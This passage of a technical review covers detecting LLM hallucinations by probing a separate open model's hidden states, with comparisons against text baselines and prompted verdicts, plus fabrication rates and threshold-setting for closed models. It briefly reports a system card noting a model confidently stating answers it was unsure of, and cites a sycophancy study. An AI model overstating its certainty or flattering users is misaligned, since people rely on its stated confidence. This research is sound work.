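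Signs that don't require knowledge of the facts, such as a typical style of invention, could keep the real figure higher. Obeso and colleagues found a small cross-reading loss for writers with up to ten times as many parameters as the reader. Nobody has yet measured how the loss grows at larger ratios with factual text. If the user can supply a source document, the reader needs less stored knowledge, but ContraTales shows that the reader may still be unable to reason well enough about what the document implies.

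### Separating knowledge from general ability

A larger reader has usually learned more facts, but it also follows long texts better and draws more inferences. Comparisons so far have varied all three at once. Knowing which one matters would help a user decide whether to use a larger reader or train a small one on texts about the subject.

Researchers could test whether larger readers close the gap by building on the work of Hron and colleagues, who divided their facts into those in the training data of both the writer and the detector, those in the writer's only, and those in neither. A new experiment could use facts about invented people, which no existing model has learned. Researchers would teach all the facts to a writer and the same half of them to a small reader and a large one. They would check that the two readers had learned this half equally well, then train a probe on each reader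 with separate facts and test it on the writer's true and false statements.

| Explanation for larger readers' advantage | Facts taught to both readers | Facts taught to neither reader |
|---|---|---|
| They know more facts | Equal AUCs, well above 0.5 | Both AUCs near 0.5 |
| They compare and infer better | Larger reader ahead | Both AUCs near 0.5 |
| They detect signs in the wording better | Larger reader ahead | Larger reader ahead |

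A test that takes less work could use existing answers to trivia questions. Researchers would ask a small and a large reader each question, then sort the writer's answers by which readers had answered correctly. If the larger reader's advantage comes from knowledge, it should appear mainly on questions that only the larger reader can answer. An advantage on questions that neither can answer would suggest that the larger reader is picking up signs in the wording, or recognising facts it cannot recall. The answers Tan and colleagues collected from Qwen2.5-7B would be a good starting point, because probes on readers with 3 and 70 billion parameters have already scored them.

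## Whether the reader's hidden states add anything to the text itself

A larger reader may detect hallucinations better because it has learned more facts or because it picks up more signs in the wording. If wording explains most of the result, a probe on a reader model is acting as a text classifier, and a much smaller program could do the same job with less compute.

The suspicion that hidden states add nothing to the text is more serious for cross-reading than for self-reading. The writer's hidden states may contain evidence that never reaches its text, such as uncertainty about a date, but a separate reader's hidden states depend only on the text it receives and its own weights. The probe's score is therefore a function of the text, and another text classifier could in principle learn to compute it.

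The reader adds facts, vocabulary and some ability to compare a claim with a document, all learned in training. A probe on its hidden states is worth using if these help it detect hallucinations better than classifiers that need less compute, but not if it mostly relies on shortcuts, such as the length of the answer.

### Asking the reader outright

The simplest alternative to a probe is to ask the reader whether any part of the answer lacks support in the document. Rathmayr and colleagues did this with their four readers, using the same input format and numerical precision as for the probes, and took the probability of "Yes" as the score. Like the probes, this method takes one forward pass. Its AUCs on RAGTruth ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for the probes. The smallest difference for any reader was 0.166 (95% interval 0.146 to 0.186).

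Among the Qwen readers, the verdict's AUC rose with model size, from 0.661 at 3 billion parameters to 0.728 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.418, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the prompt did not suit the model. Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, without examples or adjustments for each model, and describe the verdicts' AUCs as lower bounds.

The probe also learned from 15,090 labelled answers, while the verdict used no labels, and a better prompt would not remove this advantage. RAGTruth's annotators followed particular conventions, such as the one for blank fields in a record, and a general question about support does not convey them. The difference in AUC therefore reflects both information in the hidden states that does not reach the verdict and the probe's training on the annotators' conventions.

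Training the model's verdict on the same labels would separate them. Xiao and colleagues trained models to answer "yes" or "no" in this way, but for exam questions. Rathmayr and colleagues cite two language models fine-tuned to detect hallucinations, which have F1 scores of 0.839 and 0.818 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.763 for the best probe. A model's output can evidently detect hallucinations well if the model is trained for the task.

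Probes also do better than untrained verdicts in code review. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tested five models as reviewers of Python code. The probes classified 72–77% of samples correctly, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 49–52% of the time. Here too, the probes had been trained on the same kind of data they were tested on.

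For long answers, a model's verdict on the text may work better than its hidden states. In *BEAR-Bench*, Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on answers to questions about document pages, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of right answers passed. On answers from eight proprietary models, Qwen3-VL-8B was also the reader, and detectors trained on its hidden states did best, at 0.71 to 0.76. On long answers from two open models, the judge did best, at 0.80 to 0.81, even though the competing detectors could use the writers' own internal signals. Chubarova and colleagues suggest that the judge could check the written-out steps one by one.

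### Detectors that return only a verdict on the text

LettuceDetect is a 396-million-parameter model trained on the hallucinated spans in RAGTruth. It scores each token of an answer, and the highest score is the score for the whole answer. Rathmayr and colleagues ran it on the same 2,700 test answers as their probes.

| Detector | AUC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.864 | 0.792 |
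| Probe on Qwen2.5-3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| LettuceDetect and the 14B probe, averaged | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The larger probe ranks answers better than LettuceDetect by 0.030 (interval 0.015 to 0.045), but its reader has about 35 times as many parameters. LettuceDetect performs better at the default threshold.

LettuceDetect also uses its hidden states to classify text, but its developers fine-tuned the model for this task, while a probe leaves the reader model unchanged. The comparison is therefore between a small specialised model and a large general one.

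LettuceDetect had a higher AUC than the 14B probe on the Yelp descriptions (0.897 to 0.880), where answers often repeat words from the record. The two were almost equal on question answering, but the probe had a much higher AUC on summaries (0.838 to 0.746). Summaries reword their source, so matching words helps less, and a large reader's ability to recognize paraphrases may help more. The probe also did better on answers by GPT-3.5 (0.824 to 0.731) and GPT-4 (0.811 to 0.767), although each of these comparisons includes fewer than 50 hallucinated answers.

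The averaged score weights LettuceDetect at 0.45 and the probe at 0.55. Rathmayr and colleagues chose these weights on the test data, but equal weights give almost the same AUC and an F1 of 0.804. The improvement shows that the two detectors make different mistakes. Two text classifiers with different designs would probably also make different mistakes, so a fair test of the hidden states' contribution would also average LettuceDetect with another specialised classifier.

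The ranking changes on data the readers were not trained on. MiniCheck, a 770-million-parameter model that checks whether a document supports a claim, had an AUC of only 0.663 on RAGTruth, far below the probes. But on LLM-AggreFact, which Singh and colleagues kept out of their training data, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 75.0%, 5.1 to 7.9 points higher than that of their seven readers, even though the readers' training data included MiniCheck's synthetic examples. Singh and colleagues attribute this gap to their shortened documents and predict that longer documents and more varied training data would narrow MiniCheck's lead to between one and three points.

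### Comparisons with word overlap and similarity

O'Neill and colleagues compared their probe with simpler measures of how well a sentence fits its source. One was the share of new wording:

novelty = 1 − (word sequences shared with the source) / (word sequences in the output)

Novelty is the share of a summary's single words, word pairs or word triples that don't appear in the article. If 15 of a summary's 20 word pairs appear in the article, its novelty for pairs is 0.25. The researchers calculated novelty for all three and kept the highest value. They also measured the share of the summary's names missing from the article, and used an OpenAI embedding model to measure the similarity between the summary's last sentence and the closest sentence in the article. Another method they tried was Lookback Lens, which uses the reader model's attention to the article.

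On news summaries, the probe's F1 was about 15 points higher than the word-based measures' and 5 to 8 points higher than Lookback Lens's. On ContraTales, the probe scored 0.75, word overlap 0.66, missing names 0.55 and Lookback Lens 0.48. Flagging every story would score 0.67, which none of the three alternatives beat. One would expect word overlap to do poorly here, because a contradiction such as a bald man getting a haircut doesn't add a suspicious name or number.

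The probe also transferred between the two news collections with little loss, while word overlap's F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.42. Some of that drop may come from a threshold that didn't suit the new collection, since flagging everything would score higher than 0.42.

These results rule out the simplest explanation, that the probe only detects new words. But each text measure reduces the summary to a single number, while the probe can use thousands. A classifier trained on the text could have learned the wording patterns that GPT-4.1-mini uses when it invents a detail.

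### Length and type of task

On RAGTruth, answer length alone predicts hallucination with an AUC of 0.664. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that for one writer, the share of hallucinated answers rises from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. A longer answer has more room for errors, so length is a sign of risk, but it doesn't help a user decide which of two equally long answers to trust.

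Rathmayr and colleagues tested how much their probe depends on answer length by sorting the answers into ten length groups and comparing answers only within each group. The probe's AUC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so it must use much more than length. Length alone was informative only for question answering, where its AUC was 0.712, compared with 0.482 for the Yelp descriptions and 0.515 for the summaries.

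A detector can also score above chance by recognizing the type of task. Suppose there are 100 answers for each of RAGTruth's three tasks, and 70 of the Yelp descriptions and 30 of the answers for each other task contain a hallucination. A rule that flags every Yelp description and nothing else doesn't use the content of the answers, but it catches 70 of the 130 hallucinated answers (54%) and leaves 140 of the 170 supported ones unflagged (82%). The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of these two shares, here 0.68.

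*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to answers by Llama-2-7B. The rule's AUC was 0.712, close to the 0.733 and 0.746 of two versions of ReDeEP, which uses the writer's internal states. Within individual tasks, the first ReDeEP version's AUC was only between 0.40 and 0.64, because most of its apparent success came from distinguishing tasks.

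Rathmayr and colleagues' probe passes this test. Its AUC averages 0.859 across the three tasks, only 0.035 below the pooled figure. Differences between writers could still raise the AUC within a task, so a stricter test would compare answers by one writer on one task.

Length can also mislead detectors of factual hallucinations. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), using length alone to detect hallucinations in short factual answers gave a mean AUC of 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 for a Mistral model. EigenScore, which compares the writer's hidden states across several answers, had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.69, and its scores correlated with length at 0.83 and 0.89. A detector that uses hidden states may therefore measure little more than length. Newer datasets have the same weakness. In the financial questions that *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines, hallucinated answers average 76.5 words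 and faithful ones 35.0.

### Near-perfect scores on HaluEval

Singh and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.999 on HaluEval with a reader of only 0.5 billion parameters, after training partly on HaluEval examples. A model this small has learned relatively few facts and draws inferences poorly, so the near-perfect score suggests that HaluEval's wrong answers are easy to recognise from their wording or from a simple comparison with the source.

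Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes on RAGTruth, so the probes cannot have learned HaluEval's peculiarities directly. The probes transferred best to HaluEval's question answering, where the highest AUC was 0.943. Rathmayr and colleagues treat this transfer as evidence that the probes learned more than RAGTruth's labelling conventions. Three of the four reader models did better on HaluEval's questions than on RAGTruth's.

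However, *The Illusion of Progress* finds that hallucinated answers are longer in HaluEval too. A probe that learned to associate length with hallucination would therefore transfer well, and length was most informative in the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Comparing HaluEval answers of similar length would show how much of the 0.943 depends on length.

Probes can also fail to transfer between datasets. Dubanowska and colleagues trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the AUCs were close to chance.

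### A control based on the wording of answers

In May 2026, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods on six collections and proposed a control that uses no language model:

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref))

Here r_hal is the hallucinated answer and r_ref is the reference answer. The tfidf function turns each answer into a list of word counts, with rare words given more weight. The cosine is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if the answers share no words. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a detector's result as suspect if its AUC is within 0.05 of the control's.

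The table compares the control with two probes on Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA uses the hidden state of one token at one layer, and DRIFT uses the changes in hidden states between four layers.

| Collection | Text control | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
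| RAGTruth | not applicable | 0.46 | 0.47 |

DRIFT's AUC on HaluEval was 0.96, slightly below the control's 0.98. In the study's version of HaluEval, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. When DRIFT judged freely written answers instead, its AUC fell to 0.62. On HaluBench, both probes beat the control by 0.14, which is the study's best evidence that hidden states contain more than differences in wording.

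The control has an advantage because it uses the reference answer, which a user checking a closed model doesn't have. A high score shows that right and wrong answers use different words, but a detector without the reference answer might not be able to tell them apart from the words alone.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also conclude that all 22 methods perform near chance on RAGTruth, between 0.43 and 0.57, although their results include a 0.78 and a 0.39. Rathmayr and colleagues report AUCs of almost 0.9, and a likely reason for the difference is the amount of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth answers, 400 of them for training, while DRIFT trains on 49,164 inputs. Even with 5,000 training answers, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes reached only 0.73 to 0.80 before they added the projection to 512 numbers. The near-chance results therefore don't show that probes can't detect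 hallucinations in RAGTruth.

### Adding hidden states to a strong baseline

Another approach is to build the best detector possible without hidden states, then add hidden states and measure the gain. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their baseline combined the answer's identity, format and text, the prompt, and the writer's probabilities and repeated samples. In one task, the models recalled catalogue codes for cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and a code counted as an error if it did not exist. The other task was multiple choice.

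| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Codes, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Hidden states added almost nothing to the code itself, although they had a high AUC of 0.944 on their own. For Qwen, the code alone had an AUC of 0.983. The same codes could appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could memorise which ones were invented. In multiple choice, the baseline was weaker and hidden states added more.

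These were the writer's own hidden states, so the gains do not directly apply to cross-reading. Someone checking a closed model also lacks most of the probabilities and samples in the baseline, and Li and colleagues found that removing these made the gain larger. But their text classifiers used only counts of words and letter sequences, so some of the gain may come from knowledge that any large language model has, and that a larger text classifier would have too.

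Simple text baselines have had mixed success on related tasks. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-count classifier came within 0.01 to 0.08 AUC of the probes at detecting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict which capabilities a question requires. On questions with misleading surface cues, the probes got all three predictions right 60% of the time, compared with 36–39% for classifiers based on words or sentence embeddings. A hallucination test could likewise include long, specific answers that are true and short, plain ones that are false.

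### What a decisive control would compare

The existing comparisons each change several things at once. The prompted verdict had no labels, LettuceDetect was much smaller than the reader models, and the overlap measures used a single number. The embedding model in the experiment by Ashuach and colleagues was about as large as the language models, but it received only the questions.

A decisive control would be a text classifier as large as the reader, trained on the same labels and tested on writers and topics absent from training. For example, researchers could train a probe on the hidden states of an unaltered Qwen2.5-14B and fine-tune a second copy of the whole model to classify the same RAGTruth answers. They would exclude answers from both OpenAI models and answers about one type of document from training, then test both detectors on those answers. A small classifier that used only word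 counts and length would show how accurate a detector can be using shortcuts alone.

| Result on new writers and topics | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three do about equally well | Shortcuts in the text are enough |
| The fine-tuned model does best | The probe is a cheaper but weaker text classifier |
| The probe does best | The reader's original hidden states contain a more general sign than the labels teach |

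The fine-tuned model would probably do better than the probe on familiar kinds of text. Obeso and colleagues got AUCs 0.03 to 0.05 higher when they trained adapters in their readers than when they used linear probes. The probe could do better on new topics, because fine-tuning a whole model gives it more opportunity to learn shortcuts. Even if the probe did worse, it might still be the practical choice, since Rathmayr and colleagues needed only 14 to 50 minutes on one A100 to prepare each of theirs.

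## What the results mean for today's closed models

A separate reader is most useful for checking closed models, because only their developers can probe them directly. But few of the experiments used text from closed models, and most of those that did used old models or errors that the researchers had requested.

### Closed writers tested so far

In the cross-reading test by Obeso and colleagues, all five models that wrote the text were open. RAGTruth includes answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those answers date from 2023. O'Neill and colleagues used the newer GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini and instructed them to write errors. Chubarova and colleagues tested eight proprietary models on questions about document pages. The table gives the results for detectors that used a separate reader's hidden states. Its first row shows the results for the largest probe tested by Rathmayr and colleagues.

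| Closed writers | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Natural, with a source document | AUC 0.811 and 0.824 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Requested, in news summaries | F1 up to 0.99 |
| o4-mini | Requested, in short stories | F1 up to 0.84 without training the reader |
| Eight proprietary models | Wrong answers about document pages | Balanced accuracy 0.71 to 0.76 |

The last row is probably the best guide to current models, and its result is modest. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.75 might catch 75% of wrong answers while flagging 25% of correct ones. All four rows concern text based on a document or story. No published test appears to cover long answers that a closed model of 2026 wrote from memory.

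Answers from today's closed models could well be harder to check. A stronger model states more true facts that the open model reading it has not learned, and its wording may not show its uncertainty. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5's own hidden states might reveal that uncertainty, but the open model receives only the text.

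### How often recent models fabricate

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how often the writing model fabricates. Published fabrication rates for recent closed models range from below 1% to above 50%, depending mainly on the questions.

The lowest rates come from ordinary use. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of claims from GPT-5 with extended reasoning were incorrect, compared with 12.7% from o3, an earlier reasoning model. 4.8% of GPT-5's responses and 22.0% of o3's contained at least one major error. According to the news site Aigazine, a later OpenAI system card gives lower shares of incorrect claims, at 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. The GPT-5 figure is about a quarter of the earlier one, probably because the prompts or the grading changed, so a rate from one test may be a poor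 guide to another set of questions.

*HalluHard* (2026) used deliberately difficult multi-turn conversations. The table shows hallucination rates in percent, without web search before each arrow and with it after.

| Questions | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 → 35.6 | 44.8 → 33.0 | 46.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 → 52.6 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 84.1 |
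| Medical guidelines | 74.0 → 48.8 | 85.6 → 29.2 | 85.9 |
| Coding | 32.2 → 15.8 | 25.7 → 29.0 | 31.7 |
| Average | 53.8 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 30.2 | 61.9 |

Web search lowered both models' averages considerably, though not their rates on every kind of question.

Other studies counted particular kinds of detail. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the share of fabricated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, though GPT-5-mini also gave far fewer references for the same prompts. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined the software packages that five recent models named when writing code. Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of these packages did not exist. The lowest rate had hardly changed in two years, since the best model from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate for references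 but the lowest of the five for packages, so one overall rate per model would not be enough to judge a detector's alarms.

What the results mean for a closed model depends largely on whether it declines to answer when it does not know. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on facts beyond their knowledge and measured what share of their failures were wrong answers rather than refusals. The share was 98–99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini but only 3–4% for the nano and mini versions of GPT-5. Claude models averaged 11%.

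Newer models do not always decline to answer more often. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report, Claude Fable 5 came first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience test but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 when answering from memory, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

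### False alarms when fabrications are rare

Precision is the share of flagged items that are really fabricated. If a share π of all spans is fabricated, and the detector has recall r and false positive rate f, then

precision = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

Obeso and colleagues' best probes caught about 70% of fabricated spans at a false positive rate of 10%. The table applies those figures to 1,000 spans.

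| Fabricated spans | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 99 | 5% |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 200 | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 500 | 350 | 50 | 88% |

With the same detector, most flags would therefore be correct on references by Claude Haiku 4.5, but most would be wrong on everyday answers by GPT-5. These estimates are optimistic for a closed model because each probe was reading text written by the same open model whose hidden states it used.

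A detector with 27% precision can still help a person who checks its flags. If 50 of 1,000 spans are fabrications, that person looks up 130 spans instead of 1,000 and finds 35 of the 50. The other 15 are among the 870 unflagged spans, which have an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 5% for all 1,000. But a program that deleted every flagged span would remove 95 true details along with the 35 false ones.

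Obeso and colleagues ran into this problem when they had models stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. On short factual questions, reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

Rathmayr and colleagues found a similar effect on whole answers. At a threshold of 0.5, their largest probe's F1 was 0.763 on all six writers together but only about 0.40 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Most of this drop occurs because only about 10% of those two models' answers contained hallucinations, compared with 35% in the whole test set. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% has an F1 of 0.74 at the 35% rate and 0.44 at the 10% rate.

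For GPT-4, an F1 of 0.40 could mean that the probe catches 29 of the 42 hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 73 others. Most of its flags would then be wrong, but the probe is still useful, because flagging all 450 answers would give an F1 of 0.17. Averaging the probe's score with LettuceDetect's raised the F1 on text from the two closed models to between 0.56 and 0.58.

### Setting a threshold

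A score of 0.5 does not mean that an answer has a 50% chance of containing a hallucination. Rathmayr and colleagues gave hallucinated and supported answers equal total weight in training, as if each made up half of the data. If the scores were otherwise perfect, a user could convert a score s into a probability p for a writer with hallucination rate π:

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

If a model hallucinates in 10% of its answers, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 10% probability that an answer contains a hallucination, and a score of 0.9 to a 50% probability.

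The right threshold also depends on how much time a missed hallucination wastes. If checking an answer takes 2 minutes and a missed hallucination wastes 20, checking is worthwhile whenever the probability of a hallucination is above 2/20, or 10%. For the model that wrote these answers, that means a detector score threshold of 0.5. If a missed hallucination wastes only 4 minutes, the probability must be above 50%, which means a threshold of 0.9.

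Real scores follow the conversion only roughly, so the user should label some of the closed model's answers and check how the detector scores them. To get a false positive rate of 10%, the user sets the threshold so that 10% of the answers labeled as supported score above it. With 200 supported answers, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 6% to 14%.

Recall takes more work to estimate than precision. If 5% of spans are fabricated, finding 50 fabrications requires labelling about 1,000 spans, and a measured recall of 70% would then be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Both precision and recall are less certain when spans come from the same answer, because those spans tend to be similar. The sample must also be random, because checking only flagged spans leaves out the fabrications the detector missed.

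### Context the reader does not receive

The open model reading an answer may not have the system prompt, web pages and hidden reasoning behind it. No published test appears to have removed these parts one at a time, so the errors described here are inferences from how reader models work.

A company's hidden system prompt may contain facts that the reader model lacks. If a shop's prompt includes a 45-day return policy, its assistant can state the policy correctly, but a reader that has seen only the usual 30 days may flag it as a hallucination. The prompt can also change the writer's style. An instruction never to sound unsure would remove hedges that might help the reader find doubtful claims.

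If a reader model doesn't have the web pages that an assistant used, it may flag correct facts that are newer than its training data. It may also miss plausible mistakes, such as a figure that the assistant copied from the wrong row of a table. The *HalluHard* results suggest that search removes many errors but also adds facts that the reader may never have learned. When an assistant cites its pages, the user can download them and give them to the reader.

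Hidden reasoning creates a different problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its reasoning models can produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. Suppose a model adds up twelve monthly figures in its reasoning and gives only the total. An open model reading that answer with the original document can find the figures, but it has to add them itself in one forward pass. CORTEX recognises a calculated number as supported partly by following attention back to earlier tokens in the answer, and this answer doesn't include the working. The reasoning may also have included a doubt that the final answer leaves out.

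The closest evidence on missing context comes from Singh and colleagues, whose detector did worse than MiniCheck. They attribute the gap to their shortened documents, but the type of text changed along with its length, and they had not yet tested the explanation by retraining the detector on longer documents. A cleaner experiment would give the reading model the same RAGTruth answers with the full document, half of it and none of it. Researchers could extend this to system prompts and reasoning by having an open model write the text, because they could then save its whole context.

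### Running costs and upkeep

When the model that wrote the text is open, a probe can use hidden states that the model computes anyway. Cross-reading needs a second model and a second forward pass, which took 60 to 198 milliseconds in the tests of Rathmayr and colleagues. The largest reader's weights alone occupy about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so it needs a data-centre chip or an expensive graphics card. When LettuceDetect ran at the same time on a second chip, the combined check took about a third longer than the slower detector alone.

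These requirements are small compared with those of methods that need several new answers from the writer. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on open Llama and Qwen writers and found that collecting the evidence often takes more resources than computing the score. More access to the writer's internal signals raised the best achievable accuracy but did not reliably improve detection.

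Rathmayr and colleagues' procedure keeps only the first 4,096 tokens of the input, and the answer comes after the documents and the question, so 5,000 tokens of web pages would cause the whole answer to be cut off. Their longest test input was about two thirds of the limit, so they never had this problem. A user can raise the limit or select the relevant passages, but no result shows how well the probe works on much longer inputs.

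The probe works only with the reader, layer and numerical precision used in training, so users should record all three, along with the tokenizer and input format. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test readers with weights compressed to fewer bits, which many people use to save memory.

Changing the reader means training a new probe, which is quick if the labelled texts are still available. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) instead train one detector on several models and adapt it to a new model with further training. The detector, which treats the internal values for all layers and tokens like an image, is more complex than a linear probe but could help a team that often changes readers.

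A team can keep the same probe when the writer changes, but its old threshold may no longer be right. GPT-4.1-mini almost always gave a wrong answer when it did not know the right one, while GPT-5 mini usually refused. If a team switched from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5 mini and kept its old threshold, false alarms could outnumber correct ones. Teams should therefore label a new sample whenever the provider changes the model, and from time to time in case the provider changes it without notice.

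### Token probabilities from the provider

Some providers return the probabilities of a few likely tokens along with the text. These probabilities come from the model that wrote the text, so they give some of the information about its uncertainty that a reader model cannot recover. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for at most 20 tokens per position. Ellis and colleagues reported in 2026 that most commercial services expose only one value. Limits may also differ between models from the same provider, so a user should check the current documentation for the exact model before building a detector that uses these probabilities.

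Moslonka and colleagues average the entropy of the K most likely tokens over the answer's T tokens:

EPR = −(1/T) Σⱼ Σₖ pₖⱼ log₂ pₖⱼ

Here pₖⱼ is the probability of the k-th most likely token at position j. In the interest-rate example, the three options have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 1.30 bits. If the provider returned only the first two, the sum would be 0.96 bits. In practice, a longer list loses little. On text by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the ten most likely tokens left out less than 0.01% of the probability at the median position. A second version of the method learns a separate weight for each rank and also uses the highest values in the answer, since a single very uncertain position may reveal an error.

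*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) instead feeds the whole sequence of probabilities to a small neural network with 5 million parameters. The network's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for hallucinated and supported answers, was 0.670 with 20 probabilities per token and 0.593 with one. Random guessing scored 0.507. A single probability per token is therefore still useful, but it loses much of the signal.

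In this test, Llama-3.1-8B computed the probabilities while reading text from other sources, so the results can be roughly compared with those from a reader's hidden states. On RAGTruth, Shapiro and colleagues' probability-based detector had an AUC of 0.707, while Rathmayr and colleagues' probe on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states had 0.888. Both detectors were trained on RAGTruth answers, although Shapiro and colleagues also used other data. When the reader has the document, its hidden states seem to be much more useful than its probabilities.

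The writer's own probabilities may do better, especially on short answers such as the trivia that Obeso and colleagues tested. Shapiro and colleagues also tried their method on answers that Llama-3.1-8B had generated itself, and the AUC was 0.90 on SQuAD but 0.65 on questions in conversations and 0.59 on news summaries. Hidden reasoning could make the probabilities less informative, because a model that has already reached an answer may assign high probability to each word when writing it out, though this is also an inference.

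A detector built on a writer's probabilities has to be trained for that writer. When Shapiro and colleagues gave their Llama detector probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B, its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540, close to guessing. A user would need new labelled answers, with saved probabilities, for each closed model. A probe on a fixed reader avoids this. Where probabilities are available, it would make sense to combine them with the reader probe, much as Tan and colleagues combined probes on a writer and a reader.

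### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would repeat the cross-reading test of Obeso and colleagues on text written by current closed models. Researchers would give several of these models the same requests for biographies, legal summaries and references, without asking them to make errors. Half of the prompts should ask for as much detail as possible, as in the original test, and half should resemble ordinary use, where fabrications are rarer. At least two open models should answer the same prompts, so that harder questions or stricter labels alone could not explain a drop in the detector's accuracy on the closed models' text.

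A language model with web search would mark and check the spans. It should come from a different developer than the model that wrote the text, and people should recheck a random sample that includes many obscure but true statements. HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5 with fabricated spans marked, would be useful for testing the procedure, but it is small and GPT-3.5 is old.

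If an answer contains about 40 spans and 5% are fabricated, 500 answers per writer would contain about 1,000 fabricated spans. The standard error for an AUC near 0.85 would then be about 0.01, or somewhat more because spans in the same answer are related. If only 1% were fabricated, 500 answers would contain about 200 fabricated spans, and the standard error would roughly double.

The open models used as readers should range from about 3 to 70 billion parameters or more and come from at least two model families. Each would need one probe trained without any closed model's text and another trained with some of it, to show how much labelling a new closed model requires. Comparing the probes with a fine-tuned text classifier of the same size would show whether the hidden states add anything. For answers that used web search, each reader should see the text both with and without the retrieved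 pages.

The results should include the AUC and, separately for each writer, precision and recall at thresholds chosen in advance. Outsiders could run all of this, but only the developers could also train a probe on the closed writers' own hidden states and measure how much accuracy is lost by using an open model's hidden states instead.
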